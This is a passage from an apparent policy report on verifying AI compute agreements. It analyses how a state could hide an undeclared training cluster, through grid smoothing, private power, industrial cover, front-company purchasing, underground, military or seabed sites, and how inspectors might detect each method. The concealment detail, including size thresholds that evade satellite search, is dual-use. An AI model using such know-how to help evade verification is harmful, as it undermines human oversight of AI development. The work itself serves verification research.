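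Outsiders could discuss China's hidden cryptocurrency mines only because miners send their results to a pool. From the pool's data, outsiders can tell how much computing takes place, even if some of the reported locations are false. The operator of an AI cluster does not have to report its work to anyone, so a foreign verifier would not have this evidence.

### Hiding the load on the grid

A violator who stays on the grid can use batteries to smooth the site's load before it reaches the meter, as a declared site can. EasyRider's design spreads an abrupt 80 percent drop in load over tens of seconds. Honest operators also want smoother loads, since fast swings can damage generators and delay permission to connect to the grid. As smoothing spreads, a steady load will no longer be evidence that a site is not training.

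The violator could also imitate an office's electricity use by running the chips only during the day. That doubles either the length of the run or the number of chips needed, and the extra chips are more likely to show up in a chip balance.

### Generating power on site

Koopmanschap and Barten think a violator could fairly easily hide a data center of any size from the grid by generating power privately. They add that American policies encouraging data centers to bring their own generation may make such sites look normal. But on-site generation leaves other evidence, such as the purchase of the generators.

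At 40 percent efficiency, a 100-megawatt gas plant burns about 600,000 cubic meters of gas a day, which requires a pipeline or an adjacent gas field. The same plant running on diesel would need about 600,000 liters a day, or 20 tanker trucks. A 3-megawatt diesel plant needs less than one truckload a day, which few observers would notice. A violator needs no fuel deliveries if it uses gas that an oil field would otherwise burn off, but satellite images may show that the field's flare has gone out.

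Hydropower needs no fuel deliveries, but a dam that supplies a cluster sends less electricity to the grid than its water flow should produce. A verifier can estimate the flow from rainfall and reservoir levels, though small dams are harder to check this way. Output also falls in the dry season, so the cluster has to slow down or draw on the grid. Laos found that its cryptocurrency miners were using too much power during that season.

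Nuclear power is steadier, but a large reactor is hard to overlook, and in most countries IAEA inspectors already visit it. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that supplies a 100-megawatt cluster delivers a tenth less to the grid than its heat output implies. The cluster also needs another source of power when the reactor shuts down for refueling.

Wasil and colleagues mention placing a data center inside a power plant. A coal plant uses perhaps 6 percent of its output to run its own pumps and fans. In a 1,000-megawatt plant, a 10-megawatt cluster would raise this share to 7 percent, which could pass for the effect of aging equipment. A 100-megawatt cluster would raise it to 16 percent, too large an increase to attribute to aging equipment.

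### Inside a steel or aluminum works

Heavy industry offers similar cover without a new power plant. An aluminum smelter runs at nearly constant power, like a cluster, and uses about 14 megawatt-hours per tonne of metal. A smelter that makes 300,000 tonnes a year therefore draws about 480 megawatts. A 100-megawatt cluster added to the site would use as much electricity in a year as making 63,000 tonnes of metal. Inspectors could look for the discrepancy by comparing the site's electricity use with its metal shipments and deliveries of raw material. A 10-megawatt cluster would use only as much as making about 6,000 tonnes, or 2 percent of output, and the owner could blame inefficient equipment.

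Steelworks that melt scrap in electric furnaces would hide the swings of training better than smelters. From Barrier to Bridge quotes an official of Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in Texas, comparing AI data centers to steel mills because both have "very fast, very large ramps". But furnaces stop between batches and for repairs, and the mill's load should then fall close to zero. If it stays 10 megawatts higher than during earlier stops, something else in the building is running. Inspectors would not get this chance at a smelter, because the metal in its cells would solidify if the power stayed off for more than a few hours.

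## Purchases of transformers, cooling plant and generators as a sign

An AI cluster inside a steelworks or a power plant may not stand out in electricity records, but its owner still has to buy the equipment that powers, cools and connects the chips. Baker lists monitoring these purchases as one way to find undeclared data centers, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments use customs data to track key components. Suppliers usually aren't involved in hiding the project, and some receive their orders years before the first chip arrives.

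### What a 100-megawatt site has to buy

Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and an IT power of 100 megawatts, and cooling, pumps and electrical losses add 25 megawatts in the hottest weather.

Power arrives from the grid at high voltage, and transformers step it down. Three transformers that can each carry about 70 megawatts would keep the site running if one failed. Switchgear, the cabinets of breakers that route power and isolate faults, sits on both sides of the transformers. If the owner wants full backup, 42 diesel generators of 3 megawatts each would cover the load. Batteries supply power until the generators start. Running the chips for five minutes takes 8.3 megawatt-hours, about as much as 140 electric cars store.

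Engineers measure cooling in tons of refrigeration. One ton removes 3.517 kilowatts of heat, so the chips alone need:

100,000 kW ÷ 3.517 = about 28,400 tons

A site that gives off 100 megawatts of heat needs fifteen 2,000-ton chillers, not counting spares. Many sites also run coolant directly over the chips. If the coolant carries away three quarters of the heat and each pumping unit handles one megawatt, the site needs 75 pumping units.

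The number of network switches depends on how many connections each one has. In a common three-layer design that gives every chip full speed:

switches = 5 × chips ÷ ports per switch

Connecting 100,000 chips takes about 3,900 switches, each with 128 ports of 400 gigabits per second. If every link is optical and each transceiver serves two links, it also takes about 300,000 transceivers, the plug-in modules that turn electrical signals into light and back.

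The table lists the equipment in order of how strongly a large order points to AI.

| Item | Needed at 100 MW | Makers | Lead time | Other large buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast network switches | 3,900 | A few | Months | Cloud companies, supercomputer centers |
| Optical transceivers | 300,000 | A dozen or so | Months | Cloud and telephone companies |
| Liquid-cooling units | 75 | Dozens | Months | Supercomputer centers |
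| Large chillers | 15 | About ten | Six months to a year | Airports, hospitals, chip factories |
| 3 MW backup generators | 42 | About ten | One to two years | Ordinary data centers, hospitals |
| High-voltage transformers | 3 | Dozens | Two and a half to four years | Utilities, factories, wind farms |
| Switchgear | Hundreds of cabinets | Dozens | About a year | Almost any large building |
| Batteries | 8.3 MWh | Very many | Weeks to months | Carmakers, utilities, telephone companies |

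Only the transformer lead times come from published surveys. The other lead times and the numbers of makers are rough estimates.

### Early orders and revealing orders

The equipment most specific to AI arrives late in construction and is easy to move. A network switch fits in a car, and a smuggler who can bring in servers can bring in switches by the same route. Liquid cooling is harder to disguise because the supplier has to know how much heat each rack produces. An ordinary server rack gives off perhaps 10 kilowatts and a rack of the newest AI chips more than 100, so a cooling engineer can tell from the specification alone what the customer plans to run. A violator with H100s or older chips could avoid this exposure by cooling them with air.

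One can learn almost nothing about a site's purpose from a transformer order, since a paper mill may buy the same model, but the order comes very early. American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer in a survey from the second quarter of 2025, according to Power Magazine, and pv magazine USA (2026) reports waits of up to four years for the largest units. A transformer of this size weighs about 100 tonnes and needs a special trailer, so anyone watching for the delivery would probably notice it. However, a violator who takes over an old factory may find suitable transformers already in place, and a violator with its own power plant next door may not need a high-voltage connection.

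Secret training does not require backup generators or batteries. A bank's data center cannot be offline for an hour, but a training run can restart from its last saved copy, so a violator can go without backup power and lose some time in an outage. A lack of generator orders is therefore weak evidence that no secret training is taking place.

The equipment that smaller clusters need is much more ordinary. The 3-megawatt cluster that reaches 10^25 FLOP in 100 days needs about 850 tons of cooling (one mid-sized chiller), two generators and about 70 switches. It can connect to the local medium-voltage network, so it doesn't need the largest transformers. Neither does a violator who splits 100,000 H100s among twenty 5-megawatt sites. More efficient chips also reduce the equipment needed. At the ratio of power to computing capacity that Epoch AI projects for Google's newest buildings in 2028,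 a cluster equal to 100,000 H100s would draw about 22 megawatts and need four large chillers instead of fifteen.

### How inspectors followed nuclear purchases

Nuclear inspectors have tried to use purchases in the same way. Albright, Brannan and Stricker point out in *Detecting and Disrupting Illicit Nuclear Trade after A.Q. Khan* that most states that built nuclear weapons relied heavily on equipment, materials and know-how from abroad. Sellers were therefore sometimes the first to notice a secret program. In one case study from the Institute for Science and International Security's *Illicit Trade* collection, a company detected large Iranian valve orders because it examined the goods and the customers as well as the official control lists.

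The IAEA began to collect such tips systematically only after Libya's enrichment program came to light. In November 2004 it set up a trade analysis unit, which Tarvainen, who headed it, describes in *Unfair Trade* (2009). From 2006, the agency asked governments and companies to report purchase enquiries that companies had not filled and exports that officials had refused. By the end of 2007 it had approached about 20 states.

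All of this was voluntary. The agency's staff had proposed that the Board ask every member state for these reports, but the committee that considered the proposal could not agree on any recommendations. The main nuclear supplier countries told each other about refused exports but did not regularly tell the IAEA. *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick, 2007) adds that some governments were reluctant to let the agency contact their companies because its confidentiality rules kept it from sharing its suspicions in return. An AI inspectorate would face the same complaint from any government that expected help with its own export controls.

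Libya's purchases from Abdul Qadeer Khan's nuclear network show how much this kind of monitoring can miss. Its contacts with Khan went back to January 1984, according to The Daily Star's *Libya had contact with Pakistan's Khan earlier than thought*. In the late 1990s it ordered 10,000 centrifuges. Albright and Hinderstein (2006) calculate in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* that this came to about a million components, at roughly 100 parts each. The network also sent Libya machine tools and furnaces, mostly from Europe, some of which were not on the control lists. Workshops shipped parts to Dubai under false end-user certificates, which name a product's final customer, and the network repackaged the parts there for Libya (Dawn).

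Tarvainen writes that the agency detected weak signs in Libya but did not clearly understand whether they were important. In 1995 it had also obtained Iraqi memos recording a 1990 offer from Khan to help Iraq enrich uranium and build a weapon. Pakistan denied the offer, and the matter was unresolved when inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. American intelligence had watched Khan since the late 1970s, but Albright and Hinderstein say that conflicting priorities and incomplete information made American efforts to limit him ineffective. The network collapsed only after the interception of the ship bound for Libya.

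An AI inspectorate should expect weaker tips than these, because a company that sells fifteen chillers may assume they are for an airport, while a workshop that receives an order for centrifuge rotors has reason to wonder about the customer. But any order, including one for chillers, is suspicious if the registered address turns out to be an empty field.

### A state that makes the equipment itself

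To the extent that nuclear trade analysis worked, it did so because Pakistan, Iraq and Libya had to buy equipment abroad. China can buy most of the equipment in the table domestically. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* summarizes a study which found that many critical data center components are made mostly or exclusively in China. A secret Chinese site could therefore leave no trace in any other country's customs data, and the sales records would belong to companies that the government can order to keep quiet.

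China could learn more about the United States from import records than the United States could learn about China. If an American site used Chinese transformers, the manufacturers' books would list their rating and probably a delivery address. If both countries joined an agreement, inspectors would need access to Chinese manufacturers' order books to correct this imbalance, and they would have to trust that the books were complete.

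In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) expect lead times on Chinese generators, transformers and other parts to "lengthen mysteriously". They say this would be a sign that China was quietly diverting components to its own facilities.

If a state's factories are already full, diverting equipment to a large secret program may make foreign customers wait longer. But a delay is useful evidence only if it is much more likely with a secret program than without one, and transformers have had long delays without one. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market give rise to high power transformer* article reports that average lead times rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024. Between 2019 and 2025, according to pv magazine USA, demand rose by 274 percent for the transformers that connect power plants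 to the grid and by 116 percent for substation transformers. Harris and Harris concede in a footnote that outsiders would attribute the delays to higher demand, rush orders or shipping problems.

Later figures fit their prediction and the ordinary explanation equally well. Waits for power plant transformers averaged 144 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, and ColoradoBiz reports that they had passed 160 by the first quarter of 2026. Waits therefore grew by about 21 weeks a year, close to the 23 weeks a year between 2021 and 2024. These figures are averages for the American market and cover makers from many countries.

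The amounts involved make the test weaker still. China's factories produce well over a billion kilovolt-amperes of transformer capacity a year. The three large units at a 100-megawatt site total about 225,000, less than one part in 4,000, so diverting them would not visibly delay anyone. Even a diversion large enough to notice would not show that the destination was secret. Harris and Harris themselves mention a Chinese plan to invest 1 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, and equipment held back from export could easily go to sites that Beijing has announced. Holding it back could also be a trade reprisal.

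A more careful test would compare Chinese suppliers with others that face the same demand, such as Korean ones. If only Chinese deliveries slowed while Chinese output rose, and known domestic projects could not account for the difference, inspectors would have a reason to ask questions but would still not have a location.

### One order among hundreds

The construction boom also makes single orders hard to notice in countries with open markets. *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* (Marshall, 2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Wood Mackenzie that American data centers' spending on electrical equipment could grow from $20 billion to $65 billion a year by 2030. The same firm expects American data center capacity to rise from about 24 gigawatts to 110 by then, according to ColoradoBiz. That increase is equivalent to 860 new sites of 100 megawatts, or roughly 200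 a year, so an investigator would have no reason to single out one more order for three transformers and fifteen chillers.

If suppliers had to report every order above 10,000 tons of cooling, with the delivery address, inspectors could use a list of declared sites to rule out known data centers. Most of the remaining orders would be for airports, factories and district cooling plants, which inspectors could identify from a map. The rule would catch a single 100-megawatt site but not a 3-megawatt one.

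A violator could equip an undeclared site by diverting equipment from declared projects. Owners normally buy spares, so an extra chiller attracts no attention. A state with fifteen declared sites of 100 megawatts could order one extra chiller for each and use the extras at a sixteenth, undeclared site. Inspectors can count chillers at the sites they already visit and compare the serial numbers on the nameplates with the makers' delivery records, which is much less intrusive than inspecting chips. They would also have to track equipment that owners resell from canceled projects.

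A buyer could also hide its purchases behind front companies. Fitzpatrick describes how Iraq placed many orders for the same item, each below the quantity that would trigger export controls, and how Pakistan, Iraq and Iran often sent two or three buyers after one product. Splitting an order for chillers would be easier, because contractors and engineering firms routinely buy equipment for owners they don't name. But an inspectorate that collected enquiries from all the makers could notice several unrelated firms asking for the same unusual specification, which no single maker would see. Fitzpatrick also says that procurement agents often paid up to 50 percent above the market price. A premium like that would hardly stand out in today's transformer market, where ordinary customers bid against each other for early delivery.

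When inspectors cannot see equipment orders, contractors may be easier to follow. C4ADS's *Trick of the Trade* (2020), a study of commercial purchases for the Pakistani and Indian nuclear programs, followed firms that serviced India's Rare Materials Plant. Data centers need service contractors for as long as they run, because pumps, fans and transceivers keep failing.

Purchase records may be most useful after inspectors have found one hidden site by other means. Inspectors would identify the manufacturers from the nameplates on its chillers and transformers, then use the manufacturers' sales records to find what else the same buyer had ordered and where it was delivered, including any other sites that house parts of the same cluster.

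## Disguised, underground, military and underwater data centers

A buyer can order chillers and transformers through front companies, but the equipment usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. To avoid detection, a violator can disguise the site, bury it, or put it on a military base or underwater. How well these methods would work depends on how easily outsiders find data centers that nobody is hiding.

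### What satellites show when nobody hides

Epoch AI's public map of AI data centers covered an estimated 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on November 6, 2026, up from 15 percent a year earlier. The estimate is rough, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 78 percent.

To tell a data center from a warehouse, Epoch AI looks for rectangular cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators and a substation. The cooling units get the most attention. As one of its researchers told 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, they are a very useful clue to a site's power consumption. The researchers count the fans, measure their diameter and the space each unit takes up, and look up how much heat similar products remove. Then:

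IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in the building's permit corresponds to about 212 megawatts.

Estimates based on product specifications can be off by up to a factor of two in either direction, because the same unit can run at different settings. Where Epoch AI could compare its estimates with another figure, they were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. This comparison makes the model look slightly more accurate than it is, since the researchers had tuned it on the same reference data. They expect four out of five estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. Identifying the wrong type of equipment causes much larger errors. At a Microsoft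 site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building.

An error of this size hardly matters for detecting whether a 100-megawatt site exists. It matters more at declared sites, where a state could add 30 megawatts of undeclared chips to a 100-megawatt data center and stay within the margin of error. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that declared data centers contain no hidden rooms. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also points out that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to read the images, which an accused state would want to know so that it could repeat the analysis.

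Epoch AI usually gets its leads from company announcements, news stories, social media posts and other databases, not from the images. Its researchers first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. They knew the county, so they looked there for freshly cleared land, then matched the buildings to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for one of Meta's. A hidden cluster would produce few such leads, and Epoch AI acknowledges that even some sites nobody is hiding are too obscure for it to find, especially below 100 megawatts.

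Without leads, a search has to check every building in a region. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a classifier that identifies data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the four smaller ones, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

Four misses are weak evidence about small sites, because a method that finds half of them would still miss four in a row one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten also caution that the 10-megawatt figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. However, these were ordinary data centers that their owners had not disguised. Inspectors would also have to rule out false alarms. In a country with 200,000 industrial buildings, a classifier that wrongly flags one in a hundred would produce 2,000 of them.

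### Why small sites look ordinary

It makes physical sense that the classifier would fail somewhere below 10 megawatts, because cooling towers and large water-cooled chiller plants are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs this equipment but fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters, where it looks out of place. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 43 percent of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with only 3 percent of smaller ones.

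A 1-megawatt data center, with about 1,000 H100s, normally uses air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes that sit on the roof or on a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-sized offices use the same chillers. A 0.1-megawatt data center, with about 100 H100s, fits in a shipping container with two to six cooling units indoors and ordinary condensers outside. About 43 percent of American commercial buildings have packaged air conditioning of this kind.

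A 3-megawatt cluster can reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. It would be hard to identify in images, since it is close in size to the largest site that Clymer's classifier missed. Higher-resolution images would not help much, because the equipment is the same as on a hotel.

Infrared images can help identify a data center even when its equipment can't be recognized. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings whose temperature stays in a narrow range all day, because the chips and their cooling run constantly. Infrared can also show whether a finished site is in use. The monitoring company SynMax flew a thermal drone over a 50-megawatt building whose owner had reported a start date of October 2025. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* shows the rooftop cooling units in place but uniformly cold, so the building was not yet running. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre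 expansion* advertises a similar check from orbit to investors, regardless of weather, but clouds block thermal infrared light, so satellites that rely on it will have gaps.

A warm roof is not enough to identify a data center, because foundries, bakeries and cold stores also give off heat around the clock. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can tell AI data centers from other data centers.

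### A factory or warehouse

The cheapest disguise is an ordinary industrial building. A violator can lease one that already has a strong grid connection, install the servers and leave the outside nearly unchanged. Racks of AI chips are heavy enough to need a concrete slab (Fortune, 2026), but factories and warehouses usually have one.

Getting rid of the heat is harder. A 10-megawatt data center with 2,000 square meters of floor produces 5,000 watts of heat per square meter, about five times the intensity of full sunlight. A roof at 50°C radiates only about 600 watts per square meter, so fans or water have to remove the rest. Removing 10 megawatts with air that warms by 15°C takes a flow of about 550 cubic meters a second. If the air leaves at 5 meters a second, the building needs 110 square meters of exhaust openings, equivalent to a strip of wall vents 100 meters long and about a meter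 high.

Satellite images taken from directly overhead would not show vents in a building's walls. Amazon's standard data centers, which are not built to hide anything, already have no obvious cooling fans outside and can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as power per rack rises. A drone or aircraft could photograph the walls at an angle, but the state can deny it permission to fly over its territory.

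The violator can also choose a bigger building and pay some rent for mostly empty floor space. Cooling towers for 10 megawatts would be unremarkable on a 20,000-square-meter factory, because nearly half of American commercial buildings of that size have a cooling tower. At 100 megawatts the disguise is much less convincing. The walls would need 1,100 square meters of vent openings, and the cooling towers would match those of a heavy industrial plant, so the building would have to pass as one and move a plausible amount of goods in and out.

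The added cost of concealment probably wouldn't deter a government that wanted a cluster badly enough to break an agreement. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of a data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site costs $3.8 billion. If concealment doubled the cost of land, buildings and utilities, the total would rise by about a third, to $5 billion.

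### Inside a mountain or a mine

Putting a data center underground hides the building and its chillers, but not the digging. If 100,000 H100s need 20,000 square meters of floor in halls 8 meters high, miners would remove 160,000 cubic meters of solid rock, not counting access tunnels. Broken rock takes up roughly half as much space again, so there would be about 240,000 cubic meters of rubble, enough to fill 16,000 trucks carrying 15 cubic meters each. Piled on a soccer field, it would be more than 30 meters deep. The site would also need an access road, tunnel entrances, ventilation shafts and a power line or generating plant. Western intelligence agencies were watching Fordow, Iran's enrichment plant inside a mountain, before Iran declared it.

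A tunnel entrance or a spoil heap alone is a poor sign of a data center, because countries dig constantly for roads, railways, hydropower and minerals. A violator could mix the spoil from a secret hall with that from a legitimate project. Digging a hall for a 3-megawatt cluster would produce only about 500 truckloads of spoil.

Building in an existing cavity avoids most of the digging. The Lefdal data center in western Norway occupies a former olivine mine and is cooled with cold water from the neighboring fjord. Near Stavanger, the company Green Mountain runs another in a former NATO ammunition store, also cooled with fjord water. In China, Tencent built a data center in tunnels under a hill in Guizhou province, designed for about 300,000 servers. These three publicly known sites show that underground computing is ordinary engineering, and that technicians can drive in and replace a failed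 part much as they would in any other building.

Wherever the halls are, their heat has to come out. If water carries it away and warms by 10°C on the way, the flow for 100 megawatts is:

100,000,000 watts ÷ (4,180,000 joules per cubic meter per °C × 10°C) = 2.4 cubic meters a second

A data center that releases 100 MW of heat into cooling water, warming it by 10°C, needs about 2.4 cubic meters of water a second. Returning that water to a river that carries 100 cubic meters a second would warm the river by about a quarter of a degree, too little to detect from orbit. In a stream of 5 cubic meters a second, the rise would be nearly 5°C, which thermal images or a thermometer downstream would show. A deep fjord would hide the heat better than either, if the outlet were far enough below the surface.

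A site away from water has to use air for cooling, and air holds far less heat. Removing 100 megawatts by warming air 15°C takes about 5,500 cubic meters of it a second. At 10 meters a second, that flow requires 550 square meters of shaft, equivalent to a square opening 23 meters on each side, with warm air rising from it continuously.

The rock around an underground data center cannot absorb its heat, because heat would penetrate only about 6 meters into granite in 100 days. A flooded mine could absorb some, but running 100 megawatts for 100 days would warm about 21 million cubic meters of water by 10°C, which is more than most mines hold. A 10^25 FLOP training run on a 3-megawatt cluster over the same period would need only 620,000 cubic meters, so a large flooded mine could absorb all its heat without releasing much outside.

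Other sensors can help where cameras fail. Scher and Thiergart list geophysical methods that governments already use to detect underground construction, and Koopmanschap and Barten mention vibrations from fans and compressors. But the sensors have to be close to the site, so they can help check a suspected site but not search a whole country. Damping the machinery could also defeat them.

### Behind a military fence

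On a military base, fences, guards, buried rooms and classified contracts are all normal, and a government can refuse a visit on security grounds even if it has nothing to hide. North Korea used that argument in 1993 to keep the IAEA away from two suspected waste sites. The building can be a warehouse or a bunker, so it costs the same as an ordinary site, plus the cost of staff with security clearances. Only a government, or a company with its government's help, can hide a data center this way.

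The post *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* speculates that a complex under construction in southwest Beijing could hide a data center for developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across most mental work. It draws on Financial Times reporting about a high-security site of roughly 1,500 acres, ten times the size of the Pentagon, with signs of underground construction.

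The argument relies on the site having the space, the secrecy and the tunnels, but a wartime headquarters would have all three, and the Financial Times reported that American intelligence believed China was building one there. The post also compares the site's 1,500 acres with 92 acres for a campus that Meta plans in Richland Parish, Louisiana. But 92 acres is the four million square feet of floor space that Meta announced for its buildings. Meta's land covers more than 2,000 acres, which makes its site larger than the one in Beijing. Land area is a poor test in any case, because halls for 100,000 H100s would cover about five acres by the figures above, and most armies could find that much space on dozens of bases.

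Better evidence would be power and cooling beyond what a headquarters needs. Few bases draw close to 100 megawatts, so a substation of that size, or a cooling plant that removes a similar amount of heat, would be hard to explain. A 10-megawatt load would be easier to explain, because a modern command center has a sizeable data center of its own for legitimate secret work.

Rival intelligence agencies watch military bases more closely than they watch warehouses, which is a drawback for a violator. Analysts would probably notice new construction on a base within weeks, but they might disagree for years about its purpose.

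### On the seabed

Baker and colleagues warn that most search methods would struggle to find an underwater data center. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) test this concern in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* for a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s. They assume it would need 150 to 200 megawatts, more than the 100 megawatts used so far in this report, because they allow more power for networking and expect newer, denser chips.

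Underwater data centers exist, but at a much smaller scale. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft kept 864 servers in a 240-kilowatt steel capsule off Orkney, Scotland. Fewer than one percent of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, which Microsoft credited to the nitrogen inside and the absence of people bumping the equipment. Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs the only commercial sites. One is off Hainan, and another, only partly submerged, opened near Shanghai in May 2026 with 2.3 megawatts.

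Teague and colleagues assume 75 to 100 pods of 2 megawatts each, although nobody has verified a fully submerged pod that large. Spaced 15 to 30 meters apart, the pods would cover 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Power and cooling would not be a problem, since submarine cables already carry far larger loads and seawater would absorb the heat.

That heat would rarely show at the surface. The warming depends on how much water flows past:

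warming = heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the cluster × depth of mixing)

Teague and colleagues calculate how fast the current must be in a case unfavorable to the violator, where 200 megawatts of heat is released over a width of 100 meters and mixes into only the top 10 meters of water. A current of 0.17 meters per second would keep the warming to 0.3°C, which is within the sea's natural variation, and most coastal currents are faster. In nearly still water, such as a lake or a sheltered inlet, the same method gives a rise of 0.7 to 2.4°C, which a satellite could detect. Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers, but that plant has a capacity of about 5,900 megawatts and releases its waste heat at a single point on the surface.

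Inspectors who looked only for hot roofs and river outfalls would also miss an underground data center that pipes its warm water deep into a fjord.

Sound travels well under water. Underwater data center pods need transformers, which hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the power supply. Teague and colleagues estimate the combined hum at 127 to 147 decibels on the underwater scale, measured one meter from the source, compared with about 156 for an offshore wind turbine. In shallow coastal water, a floating listening device would have to be within 5 to 20 kilometers to pick out the hum. A country's territorial sea extends 22 kilometers from its coast, so a foreign navy would usually have to place the device inside it without permission. The type of device Teague and colleagues consider also lasts only eight hours.

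Hearing the hum would be only weak evidence of an underwater data center, because ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations produce the same tone. Inspectors could confirm a suspicion with a small underwater robot that maps the seabed by sonar and could cover a few hectares in a handful of passes. But the robot is noisy, so an alert navy would probably notice it. Teague and colleagues think an agreement would have to explicitly grant the right to use such robots.

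The sea hides a data center better than any building on land, but it makes repairs nearly impossible. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 run, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would stop unexpectedly about every half hour. Some stops need only a restart, but others require someone to unplug a faulty optical connector, clean it and put it back. The nitrogen that protected Microsoft's underwater servers would not prevent those faults. One vendor claims it can raise its lighter pods in 4 to 16 hours, but nobody has verified this. A state could install many spare chips and connections instead of making repairs, but Teague and colleagues still expect severe delays.

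Building the cluster would also be conspicuous. Its pods would have to withstand pressure for years, and only 14 to 17 countries have yards that can build full-sized submarines. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle power cables. These ships normally broadcast their position, and radar satellites can find those that stop broadcasting. A state could lay the cable before an agreement took effect, or under cover of an offshore wind farm, which needs similar cables and ships and makes the same hum. Highlander's Shanghai site already takes most of its power from a wind farm. Even then, repair ships would keep returning to the same spot once the cluster was training.

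A cluster on the seabed would also be vulnerable if a rival located it. Explosions wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022, and years later governments still disagreed about who was responsible. Even an underwater loudspeaker playing a tone of around 5 kilohertz can disrupt hard drives within minutes.

### Comparing the four

The baseline for building time comes from sites tracked by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, while GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years. The other entries in the table are rough judgments for a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

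| | Building time | Repairs | Discovery during construction | Discovery once running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory or warehouse | One to two years, less in an existing building | Normal | Fairly unlikely | Likely, from cooling, heat and power supply |
| Underground | Three years or more if newly dug, one to two in an existing mine | Nearly normal | Likely if newly dug, unlikely in a mine | Unlikely beside deep water, otherwise possible |
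| Military base | As for the building or tunnel used | Normal, with cleared staff | Likely, but analysts may mistake its purpose | Possible, but hard to confirm without a visit |
| Seabed | Unknown, probably the longest | Very poor | Likely | Unlikely, except through repair ships |

Nobody has measured any of these chances. The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development, tried to model covert projects. *Additional Research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions and remain substantially uncertain.

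Teague and colleagues nevertheless rank the seabed well behind sites on land. A disguised factory receives its equipment in ordinary shipments, and its workers attract no attention. Teague and colleagues accept that land sites may be easier to find once they are running, but think this matters less than the difficulty of hiding marine construction. That seems right for a cluster of this size. A state with an old mine beside a fjord or large river would be better off still, since it could avoid both the digging and the hot roof while keeping technicians on site.

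At 3 megawatts, the ranking of the options hardly matters because the cheapest is good enough. Little about a 600-square-meter hall in an industrial park, with a few ordinary air-cooled chillers, would stand out in satellite images, so a violator would gain little by paying for a tunnel or a submarine cable.

If a violator tries to avoid discovery by building before an agreement begins, old satellite images could still reveal the construction. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have covered most of the world's land every few days since the late 2010s, and the images are free. Epoch AI uses them to see when builders cleared land for a data center. Each pixel covers 10 meters by 10, so a 20,000-square-meter building takes up about 200 pixels and a 600-square-meter hall about six. Inspectors who suspect a tunnel could look up when the spoil heap appeared and how fast it grew, even if the digging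 ended years before the agreement.

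## Inferring hidden training from the models a country produces

Heat, power use and transformer orders are signs of the building that houses a hidden cluster. A verifier can also examine the AI models a country releases. If a model is better than the country's declared compute could have produced, someone may have trained it on undeclared compute.

The verifier first measures how capable the model is, then looks for an earlier model of about the same ability and estimates how much compute its developer used. Because training methods improve, the newer model will have needed less:

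compute needed = compute of the earlier model ÷ (improvement per year)^(years between the two)

Finally, the verifier compares the result with the training the country declared.

Suppose a country's new model matches one that another developer trained eight months earlier with 10^27 FLOP, and the country's largest declared run used 10^26 FLOP. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. That is a factor of 3.3 over eight months, so the country would have needed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times what it declared. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a rate ten times higher. At that rate, the country would have needed only about 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and its declaration appears accurate.

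Inspectors using the lower rate would look for about 59,000 H100s, enough to do the missing 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, while those using the higher rate would find no missing compute to search for.

Even a real shortfall would point to unreported training but not necessarily to an undeclared site, because the country could have trained the model in a declared data center.

### Measuring what a model can do

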